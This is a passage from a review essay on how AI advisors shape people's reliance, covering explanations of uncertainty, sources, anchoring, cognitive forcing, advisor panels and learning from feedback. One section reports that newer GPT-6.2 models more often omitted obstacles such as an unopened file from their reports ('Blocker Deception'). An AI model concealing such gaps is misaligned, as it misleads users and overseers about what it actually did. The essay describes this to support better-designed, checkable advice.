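| None | 72.8 | 35.5 |

The type of explanation did not reliably affect reliance, confidence or trust. Participants used the AI's verdicts less when its certainty was low (47 percent, versus 63 percent when it was high), but explaining its certainty had no detectable further effect.

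The explanations of uncertainty may just have been hard to understand, and some participants called them contradictory and confused. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged it false "with 31% certainty", which is puzzling, because a claim with a 31 percent chance of being false is more likely to be true. The figure was calculated from the spread of the model's probabilities and didn't estimate how often such verdicts are right. The explanation then listed phrases in the claim and the documents that matched or conflicted.

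A clearer explanation would have told readers what the answer depended on. According to one of the documents, a windmill on a bad site may never generate as much energy as it took to build, while one on a good site could do so within three years. The assistant could have written that the claim is false of windmills in general but may be true of some on poor sites. This experiment therefore provides little evidence about explanations of doubt that identify a fact or ambiguity the reader can look into.

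### Whether people open the sources

In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, participants opened a source for 26 percent of the answers that came with links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. But in the experiment by Warren, Sun and colleagues, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

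The documents in the fact-checking experiment appeared on the same page as the claim, while the chatbot's links led to other websites. This probably explains much of the difference, but the tasks also differed. The fact-checking participants had to assess the AI, and the researchers had redesigned the task after early testers concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. Someone who wants a quick answer about heating costs has less reason to read anything else.

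Explanations may discourage people from opening sources. In the fact-checking experiment, 83 percent of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent in the two groups that received one. Some of the people who read less may have learned enough from the explanation, since they relied on wrong verdicts about as often as the others. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions.

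When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source still usually answered incorrectly, even though the sources were mostly accurate. They were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened sources also took longer, averaging 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.1. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may account for some of the gain.

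Readers also judge evidence by its appearance. Warren, Sun and colleagues removed source names from their documents, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style or its use of statistics. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players working in teams. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Teams were more likely to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question. The best predictors of a right answer, though, were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was.

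Evidence from the question itself was a better guide. It was the only feature that ranked among the top six predictors of both the teams' trust and the AI's accuracy, and teams abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when explanations cited specific clues. The researchers did not vary the explanations at random, so the AI may have cited clues more often on easier questions.

These results suggest that an AI advisor should put the relevant sentence from a source, along with the source's name, beside the claim it supports, so that the user can compare the two without leaving the page. A program should confirm that the sentence appears in the source, since readers may find a false quotation just as convincing as a real one. It is not enough for the correct information to be available somewhere else. In a case that Blanchard and colleagues describe, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible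 for misleading information from its chatbot even though the right information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Evidence for and against

The kinds of support described so far all accompany a single recommended answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that decision aids instead help people test the possibilities they are considering. In this approach, which he calls "evaluative AI", the AI gives evidence for and against each possibility without necessarily recommending one. For example, *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows which features of a skin image count for or against each possible diagnosis of skin cancer.

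One way to produce such evidence is to calculate its weight. For a boiler inspection, the weight of a piece of evidence is

weight = log₂ (how common it is among boilers that pass / how common it is among boilers that fail)

Suppose 70 percent of boilers like the house buyer's pass, so the odds of passing are 7 to 3. A full service record is twice as common among boilers that pass, which gives it a weight of +1. Rust on the flue is four times as common among boilers that fail, so its weight is −2. Each positive point doubles the odds, and each negative point halves them. The total is −1, which halves the odds to 3.5 to 3, or about a 54 percent chance of passing. Adding the weights is valid only if the service record and the rust are unrelated among boilers that pass, and also among those that fail.

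A buyer who is told only "54 percent" can do little except pay for an inspection. If the assistant also lists its evidence, she can check it against what she knows. For example, if she has looked at the flue and found that the "rust" in the seller's photograph is brown paint, she can drop that item, and the chance of passing rises to 82 percent.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this approach that used weights of evidence. People who saw evidence for and against made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely to rely on the AI too little than people who saw a recommendation. This is a predictable drawback of withholding a recommendation, and it grows as the advisor becomes more accurate than its users.

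Weighing evidence also takes more effort than accepting an answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) suggests that people may prefer simple recommendations, and that the extra effort is worthwhile mainly when a decision has serious consequences and the person has time to explore it. Miller also accepts that recommendations may work best when someone must make a great many decisions. The house buyer might want a list of evidence when choosing a house, but not for every question about its plumbing.

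A list of options can also help people defend what they already think. When one of the AI teammates in Gor and colleagues' quiz repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5 percent of the time. Teams that relied on the AIs' stated confidence to settle disagreements were right only about half the time. A user who reads evidence for and against a claim could similarly remember only the evidence she agrees with.

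An advisor that refuses to draw a conclusion also risks being deliberately vague, which Claude's constitution rejects. It can avoid this by listing the evidence and then giving its own estimate, though some users will skip to the estimate.

### Saying what the advisor did not check

Sources and evidence show what an answer is based on, but the user also needs to know what is missing. Gaps are harder to see when an assistant works as an agent, opening files and running searches by itself, because the user may see only the finished result.

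In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that its two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". Instructions that the company added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so developers can reduce them without retraining the model.

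Suppose the house buyer asks the assistant to base its heating estimate on the seller's energy certificate, which would give the estimate a 97 percent chance of being right. The file won't open, so the assistant assumes that the loft is uninsulated, which lowers the chance to 70 percent. An error would cost her £200, and checking the estimate would take £10 worth of her time. If the assistant doesn't tell her about the assumption, she will see no reason to check, because she will think her average loss without a check is £6, when it is actually £60.

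Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that users behave differently when an AI states that it has no data behind an answer. They doubt that organisations will volunteer such statements, which make a product look worse. In another study they reviewed, telling people where an AI tends to fail helped them find its errors in three subject areas. General warnings had weaker and less consistent effects.

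The software around an agent usually records which files failed to open and which searches returned nothing. Instead of relying on the model to report these failures, developers can use a second program to compare the record with the final answer and add any that are missing. The program should leave out failures that didn't affect the answer, because users would soon ignore a list of every failed search, just as they would a hedge on every sentence. For the heating estimate, two sentences are enough: "I couldn't open the energy certificate, so I assumed that the loft has no insulation. If it has some, the cost will be closer to £2,000 than £2,600."

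## Showing advice before or after the user's own answer

An assistant usually gives its reasons and sources along with its answer. By the time the house buyer starts checking them, she has already read "£2,600", and any estimate she makes will start from that figure.

### How early advice anchors a user

A number that someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The pull is stronger if they see the number before the facts. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated quantities after seeing background information and a high or low anchor. The researchers divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a score of 0 means the estimate equalled the anchor. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came before the background information and 0.68 when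 it came after.

Suppose the assistant's estimate of £2,600 is too high because the loft is in fact insulated. If the buyer has already guessed £1,800, she can see an £800 gap that needs explaining. If she reads £2,600 first and her guess moves halfway towards it, she guesses £2,200. The gap is now only £400, and she may take her guess as rough confirmation of the assistant's figure, even though that figure influenced it. Her errors are also now correlated with the assistant's, so she gains less by combining the two estimates.

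AI advice influences experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts who had already made their own estimate moved about halfway to an AI's figure (an average weight of 0.51), and that they seemed to move further under time pressure. Moving halfway is reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but time pressure doesn't make the AI more accurate.

### Making people think first

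An assistant can show its advice immediately, as most chatbots do. It can also wait until the user presses a button, impose a delay meant to get her thinking, or withhold the advice until she commits to an answer, which she may then revise. Researchers call these last three designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears. A button adds little in a chatbot, where typing the question is already a request. Some search engines show an AI summary above the results even when the user hasn't requested one.

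Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared these designs using photographs of meals. Their 199 participants had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75 percent of the time. Each participant worked through two blocks of questions, each with a different design, drawn from these and three exploratory ones:

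- no AI
- the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once
- the same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure
- the suggestion and explanation at the click of a button
- the suggestion and explanation after a 30-second wait
- the suggestion and explanation after the participant's own answer

The table combines the two designs that showed advice at once and the three that made people think first. All figures are percentages.

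| | No AI | Advice at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64 | 48 |
| Made the best swap overall, AI wrong | 18 | 3 | 9 |

Making people think first cut overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64 to 48 percent, but people still did much worse than if they had never seen the wrong advice. It didn't improve accuracy across all the questions. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time after thinking first and 72 percent when they saw the advice at once. The three designs that made people think first didn't differ reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for a first answer over having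 people press a button or wait to see the advice.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them, but these differences were not reliable. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the systems they liked and trusted least. A developer who chooses a design by user ratings may therefore pick the one with which users miss the most AI errors.

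The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thought, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, thinking first raised their share of best swaps from 2 to 11 percent, while the others' rise from 3 to 6 percent was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing designs could widen the gap between the two groups. But on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount (from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent). The people who gained most also liked the forcing designs less.

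Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested another way to make people think, showing them only part of an explanation. This reduced overreliance in two studies, one on finding the shortest path through a network and the other on correcting spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

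### Tests with chat systems

Most studies of reliance on AI ask participants for their own answer before showing them the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty did this, and only four showed the advice from the start. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices. Chatbot users mostly read the AI's answer before forming their own, so published rates of overreliance may be too low for them.

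*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) compared offering ChatGPT's help from the start with offering it after people had a chance to answer on their own. The 130 participants solved the bat-and-ball puzzle and the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle about whether to switch doors, by choosing from five options. Those with AI could click on three prewritten prompts, and ChatGPT's replies were always correct. People without AI got 33.0 percent right, people who had the prompts from the start got 48.8 percent, and people who got the prompts later got 66.7 percent. The last group could skip the first answer, but almost nobody did. Those first answers were right 38.5 percent of the time, so the gain came after the AI became available.

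The benefit of answering first probably came from asking the AI for more help. People who answered first used an average of 1.33 prompts, compared with 0.63 for those who had the prompts from the start. Trying a puzzle first may have shown them that it was harder than it looked. The study shows that answering first can reduce underreliance, but not how it affects overreliance, because the AI was never wrong. The group that answered first also saw each puzzle twice, which may have helped by itself.

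On longer tasks, the best order depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer over water it had polluted. They had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay. A GPT-4o chatbot with access to the documents was available for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on their reliability, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

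With 10 minutes to write, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Those who had it only early on averaged 3.80 and those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, compared with 2.75 for people without it. With 30 minutes, people who began alone tended to score higher. Those who then got the chatbot for the last third also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it. The extra 20 minutes made little difference for people who had the chatbot from the start. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so users probably can't tell which order works best for them.

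Among doctors the order seems to matter less. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. In both versions, the AI then summarized where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85 percent with the AI first, 82 percent with the AI second and 75 percent with conventional resources. A three-point gap among 70 people is weak evidence that either order is better. *AI Consilium* (2026) points out that clinicians working with the AI were not clearly more accurate than the AI alone.

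### Where to place an AI summary

Users often see advice alongside evidence they could read themselves, such as an AI summary above the customer reviews it summarizes. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which people read first. Their 278 participants considered buying four Amazon products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They read the product description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. After each stage, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it from 1 to 5.

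The researchers edited Amazon's own summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, and chose reviews that were all positive or all negative. Every participant saw all four combinations of summary and reviews. The table shows how far the summary moved people's opinion of the product toward its verdict, in points on the five-point scale. The figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model for someone with an average earlier rating.

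| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The summary had roughly twice as much influence when it came before the reviews as when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when they conflicted with the summary, people moved more towards the reviews. So reading the reviews could correct a bad first impression from the AI. Everyone in this experiment had to read them, though, and people who stopped at the summary would miss that correction.

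People also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews 16 percent of the time, but it influenced their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28 percent of cases. Warning people to be sceptical of AI may therefore not help those who already think they are ignoring it.

The task had no right answer, so the experiment could measure influence but not error. The summaries were also more one-sided than real ones, and nobody spent any money. Still, moving a summary below the evidence takes a developer almost no work, and the user has no extra typing to do. The assistant could show the house buyer the relevant line of the energy certificate first, with its £2,600 estimate underneath.

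### Panels of AI advisors

A user can also ask several AI systems the same question. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people one, three or five AI advisors. In the first study, 260 participants recruited in Japan each made 50 predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They answered alone, read the advisors' predictions and reasons one after another, and then answered again. Each advisor was a small statistical model that was right 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4o put its reasons into words.

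On the income task, average accuracy was 70.6 percent with one advisor and 73.7 percent with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 percent. There was no reliable difference on the reoffending task, and five advisors were not reliably better than one on any task. If the advisors had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right 78 percent of the time with three advisors and 84 percent with five. But the advisors had all learned from the same data, and participants didn't simply follow the majority.

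Agreement among the advisors had a strong effect. The table covers the three-advisor groups and cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| | Panel unanimous | Panel split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the panel's right answer: income | 90 percent | 46 percent |
| Adopted the panel's right answer: reoffending | 54 percent | 31 percent |
| Adopted the panel's right answer: dating | 59 percent | 37 percent |
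| Kept own right answer: income | 21 percent | 60 percent |
| Kept own right answer: reoffending | 42 percent | 75 percent |
| Kept own right answer: dating | 32 percent | 65 percent |

People became more confident when the panel was unanimous and less confident when it was split. With five advisors, one dissenter reduced switching to the majority's answer from 67 to 38 percent on questions about reoffending and from 65 to 42 percent on questions about dating. When the panel split three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy, and some participants said the disagreement confused them.

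Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this partly to pressure to conform. Some participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority, but only 3 of 18 correlations between such feelings and switching were significant. In a second study with 88 new participants, giving the advisors faces, names and a conversational tone had no reliable effect on accuracy or reliance. Much of the switching may have been sensible. If three advisors are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is about 93 percent likely to be right, compared with 70 percent if the advisors are copies of one another.

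Users can't see whether several AI advisors share a model or sources, so three chat windows running the same model can look like three separate opinions. A product that shows several advisors should therefore disclose any such overlap and display any dissenting view with its reasons.

### The case against asking first

Once people have committed to an answer, they may defend it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the right answer only 64.3 percent of the time. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, participants with a single advisor rejected right advice in 41 to 64 percent of the cases where their own answer was wrong, depending on the task. Neither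 study had a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much of this resistance came from answering first.

Asking for the user's answer first also has little benefit when she has no basis for a guess. Suppose the standard deviation of errors is 40 for the user and 10 for the assistant. Copying the assistant would give her a mean squared error of 100, and combining the two estimates perfectly would only reduce it to 94. If she instead gave the advice the typical weight of 0.39, her mean squared error would be 611.

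The user's view can also anchor the assistant. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published medical cases to 21 configurations of eight models, with and without a clinician's notes. When the notes left out the right diagnosis, the models listed it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and 29.8 for GPT-4o, though Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. With expert notes, the models listed it 20.4 points more often, partly because they could copy it from the notes.

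In the three newer models tested, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes. A developer can also have the model write its estimate in a separate run that leaves out the user's guess, then compare the estimate with the guess. The model still needs any facts the user has supplied, such as the floor area.

### Choosing when to ask

Buçinca and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation. Thinking first raised the share of right choices by 19 points when the AI was wrong and apparently lowered it by 5 points when the AI was right. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right, a wrong decision costs L, and thinking first costs c in time. The average gain from asking first is then

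gain = [0.19 × (1 − p) − 0.05 × p] × L − c

If a mistake costs the house buyer £200 and a guess takes £1 worth of her time, asking for her guess first gains her about £8 when the assistant's answer is 60 percent likely to be right, but loses her about £9 when it is 95 percent likely to be right. If a mistake costs only £20, asking first isn't worthwhile even at 60 percent. These rates come from one task, and the 5-point loss is uncertain, but they suggest that an accurate assistant shouldn't ask first by default. Buçinca and colleagues likewise propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

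| Situation | When to show the advice |
|---|---|
| Little is at stake, or the user is in a hurry | At once |
| Much is at stake, the answer is doubtful and the user knows something relevant | After asking for her view, which she can decline to give |
| Much is at stake but she has no basis for a guess | After asking for facts she can supply, with the evidence above the conclusion |
| She often asks the same kind of question | At once for most questions, after asking for her view on a few important ones |

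The last row is a judgement about habit. A user who has to enter a guess before seeing each of forty answers a day will probably start typing anything to get past the request.

In a chat, the assistant can ask for the user's own answer in one sentence: "Before I give you my estimate, roughly what do you think the heating will cost, and what are you basing that on?" If the buyer guesses £1,800 from her current bills, the assistant can reply that it estimates £2,600, that her bills are for a different house, and that it has assumed the loft is uninsulated, which she should check first. If she ignores the question and asks for the estimate again, the assistant should give it to her.

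## Helping users learn from advice over time

A buyer who asks the assistant about the heating costs of a dozen houses could learn to estimate those costs for the next house herself. She could also learn when to trust the assistant, for example that its figures are good for modern flats and poor for old cottages. Knowing how reliable the assistant is may not enable her to make her own estimate, and even if she becomes good at estimating heating costs, she may still believe whatever it writes about roofs.

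### Learning when to trust the advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust their trust in an advisor to match its record. In each of four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was right. Its assigned answers gave it a good or bad record over the first four conversations, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

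The third experiment had 420 students. Half the groups learned the right answer after each question. Some students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. For the fifth question, the researchers picked the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of students who switched to the wrong answer.

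| | Advisor right four times before | Advisor wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67 | 21 |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38 | 48 |
| Hint, with feedback | 25 | 6 |
| Hint, without feedback | 19 | 16 |

With feedback, students followed the advisor with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, 48 percent of students still gave up a correct answer because of an advisor that had been wrong every time. The difference between 48 and 38 percent could easily be due to chance.

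Feedback taught these students which advisor to trust, but not which of its answers to trust. The 67 percent accepted a wrong answer because the advisor had a good record. A user who has learned that an assistant is nearly always right will tend to accept its rare errors, so she still needs some sign of which answers are doubtful.

Feedback also protected people less when they were unsure of their own answer, as people who consult an assistant often are. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. With feedback, the advisor that had always been wrong still persuaded 61 percent of people. Without it, that advisor persuaded 89 percent, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90 percent.

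The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. All 263 people who received advice also got feedback. Over all five conversations, they ended up with the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human's 65 percent. A perfect record over the first four questions made the AI more persuasive on the fifth than a mixed record did (90 percent against 55), but made no reliable difference for humans (51 against 45). However, the human advisors had to argue for randomly assigned answers, which contradicted their own first answer about half the time. They often explained even the right answers badly, so the experiment doesn't show how the AI compares with human experts.

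Trust in the AI was high from the start. In the first conversation, before it had any record, GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisors persuaded 50 percent. Jones and colleagues conclude that AI systems mostly lose trust through visible errors rather than earn it through good answers. Designers therefore can't assume that users will be wary of a new product until it has proved reliable.

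Five short conversations in one session may be a poor guide to months of use. The participants earned nothing extra for being right, and few commercial assistants are wrong four times in a row. A user of a good assistant may check many answers before she sees an error, which is a reason to show her the assistant's record on a large set of test questions.

### Noticing errors without feedback

The students who got no feedback noticed some of the advisor's errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the advisor persuaded them 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted its wrong answers trusted it no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

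People can sometimes judge an advisor without feedback. In *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people use an advisor's agreement with them as a clue, and give it more weight when they are confident in their own answer. Suppose a user is right on 80 percent of the two-option questions she feels sure about, and her advisors' errors are independent of hers. An advisor who is right 90 percent of the time will agree with her on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of those questions. One who is right 60 percent of the time will agree on 56 percent, so over many questions she can tell which advisor is more accurate.

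If she is right only half the time, the clue disappears because both advisors agree with her on half of the questions. This happened in Jones and colleagues' design because each student had been confidently right on two of the first four questions and confidently wrong on the other two.

Users can also trust an advisor too much because it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung found that trust became distorted when the advisor's errors were correlated with the participant's own. If a user is right 80 percent of the time, an advisor who makes exactly her mistakes is also right 80 percent of the time but always agrees with her, so it looks better to her than an independent advisor who is right 90 percent of the time. An assistant that gives way whenever she objects will gain undeserved trust in the same way.

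### When the truth arrives late or never

Immediate and definite feedback is rare outside a laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice arrive late, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that some historical and political questions never get a settled answer. They tested no remedies, so the suggestions below are untested.

When the outcome won't be known until much later, the assistant can save its estimate, the user's guess and the assumptions behind both, then ask what happened. A year after the purchase it might write, "I estimated £2,600 and you guessed £1,800. What did the heating come to?" If the answer is £2,300, the user needs to know whether the winter was mild or gas was cheap before deciding that the estimate was poor. The comparison would also help her judge her own guesses. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people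 who got feedback did not keep the AI's level of confidence after the AI was removed.

Late feedback is also one-sided. If the £2,600 figure puts the buyer off the house, she will never see its heating bills, so she won't find out whether the assistant's high estimates keep steering her away from good houses.

She can get quicker feedback by asking about something she already knows. She pays £1,800 a year to heat her present home, so she could describe the home without mentioning the bill and ask for an estimate. If the assistant's estimate is £2,340, which is 30 percent too high, its £2,600 estimate for the new house may be too high as well. Correcting for the same percentage error gives £2,000. One comparison is weak evidence, but it takes a minute and gives her a fact that the assistant's wording can't influence. An assistant could suggest this test itself.

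Users sometimes never learn whether the advice they received was right. A home buyer who asks whether the seller would have accepted £10,000 less, for example, may never find out. The assistant can point to the parts of its answer that she can check, such as recent sale prices in the street. It can also give its record on the most similar questions with known answers, while making clear that they differ slightly from hers. A developer shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that such advice is good, because users can't complain about errors they never discover.

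### Picking up the advisor's sense of scale

Advice on earlier questions can also improve the estimates people make on a new question before they see advice on it. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) had 189 students estimate distances between European capitals. After ten estimates alone, one group continued without advice. The others made 20 more, and each time they gave a first estimate, saw one from an earlier participant, and then answered again.

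Without advice, the average error of people's first estimates stayed about the same, at 65 percent of the true distance in the opening stage and 70 percent later. It fell from 60 to 49 percent for people with a single advisor, and from 66 to 46 percent for people whose advisor changed each time. People with advice made final estimates that were 28 percentage points more accurate than those of people without it. Their first estimates were already about 23 points more accurate, so only 5 points came from adjusting to the advice on the question at hand.

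Two further experiments varied the quality of the advice. In one, 132 students estimated the weights of objects such as a hammer. The average error of their first estimates was 199 percent without advice, 120 percent with a middling advisor and 84 percent with the best one. The worst advisor neither helped nor reliably harmed them. In the other, 160 students estimated distances with advice from the best or worst of 76 earlier participants. The best advisor improved their first estimates by about the same amount whether or not they knew how good the advisor was.

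Schultze and colleagues think that people learn the right scale. If the buyer's guesses are always 30 percent too low, she will guess £1,400, £1,820 and £2,100 for three houses that cost £2,000, £2,600 and £3,000 to heat. After seeing the assistant's figures a few times, she can raise all her guesses. Their further analyses support this explanation, because errors of scale shrank while errors in ranking the items hardly changed. The buyer would make better guesses without learning why one house costs more to heat than another.

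The average gains may overstate what a typical person learns. Some participants began with wild estimates, and the advisors did better mainly because few of them made such wild estimates. In the first experiment, initial estimates improved for 64 percent of the people with advice, compared with 55 percent of those without it.

These results change how a low weight of advice should be interpreted. Someone who barely moves towards the advice on each question may already have absorbed the advisor's scale from earlier questions. Schultze and colleagues suggest that this could account for part of egocentric discounting. Users can also pick up an assistant's errors this way. If the assistant's heating estimates tend to be 20 percent too high, the user's own estimates may drift upward too, and their agreement with the assistant's will then be a weaker check.

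Unlike Jones and colleagues' participants, these students could tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback. The type of question may explain the difference. Someone who has no idea how far London is from Rome can still see that 30,000 kilometres is absurd, but neither answer to a two-option question looks absurd, especially when a fluent argument supports it. This is a reason to give users quantities where possible. However, the advice in Schultze and colleagues' experiments was a number from another person, with no reasons or stated confidence.

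### Leaving the last step to the user

To estimate costs well, the buyer also has to learn facts, such as how much a bare loft adds to the bill. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested which forms of AI assistance teach people such facts. People saw two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat. Three questions tested each fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. People answered the first alone, the second with some form of help, and the third alone.

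Each of three experiments, with 221 to 268 people each, tested one form of AI help and two kinds of feedback without AI. With one kind, people saw only "correct" or "not quite" after answering; with the other, they also saw an explanation. The table shows people's improvement from the first question as a share of the improvement possible. Someone who went from 60 to 80 percent correct would score 0.5.

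| AI help | With the AI's help | Later, alone, after AI help | Later, alone, after bare feedback | Later, alone, after feedback with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after the user's own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of advice helped people at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than feedback alone did. A replication confirmed this result. Asking people to answer first, which has reduced overreliance in some experiments, produced no extra learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people can follow a recommendation without thinking about the explanation, but have to work out the answer themselves when they see only the explanation.

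The assistant could do the same for a buyer who wants to learn. It could tell her that a similar house with an insulated loft costs £2,000 a year to heat and that a bare loft adds about £600, then let her add the two figures. This works only if the last step is easy and the explanation is correct, as every explanation in this experiment was. People who enjoy effortful thought learned more from the explanations than others did (0.39 against 0.26). The experiments measured learning within a single short session.

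### Explaining the user's likely mistake

Many users will want a recommendation, and a recommendation can still teach them something if its explanation addresses what they would otherwise have thought. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters, such as a retired woman of 62 who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants made 5 choices alone, 14 with a simulated AI that was right on 71 percent of them, and 5 more alone.

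The ordinary explanation listed every reason for the AI's choice of pilates. The "contrastive" explanation began by noting that many people would choose resistance training. It then covered only the point on which the two differ, that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers produced these explanations in four steps:

1. One model picks the best exercise, using weights learned from an expert's choices.
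2. A second model, trained on ordinary people's choices, predicts the most likely wrong answer.
3. A program finds where the two exercises differ in intensity, goal or preference.
4. A language model puts the difference into words.

| Help in the middle stage | Correct later, alone (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Ordinary explanation | 39 |
| Contrast with the likely mistake | 47 |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41 |
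| Contrast with the user's own first answer | 43 |

People who saw the likely mistake later scored 8 points higher without the AI than people who saw ordinary explanations, equivalent to two more right answers in 25 decisions. The two groups were about equally accurate while they had the AI's help. The advantage over people who saw a random alternative was not quite statistically significant, so part of the benefit may come from comparing any two options.

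Contrasting the AI's choice with the user's actual first answer taught people no more than contrasting it with a predicted answer. It also made them feel less competent and less free to choose. These feelings were a poor guide to learning, since people who felt more competent had not learned more.

The contrast did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58 percent of the time, whether they saw the ordinary explanation or the one that contrasted its choice with their predicted mistake. The alternative shown in those cases was even worse, which made the AI's error look good by comparison. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using contrasts when the AI is confident. For the house buyer, the assistant could write, "Many people start from their current bills, but this house has a bare loft, which adds about £600 a year." If it has only guessed at the state of the loft, the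 same sentence could teach her something false.

### Students who practised with AI

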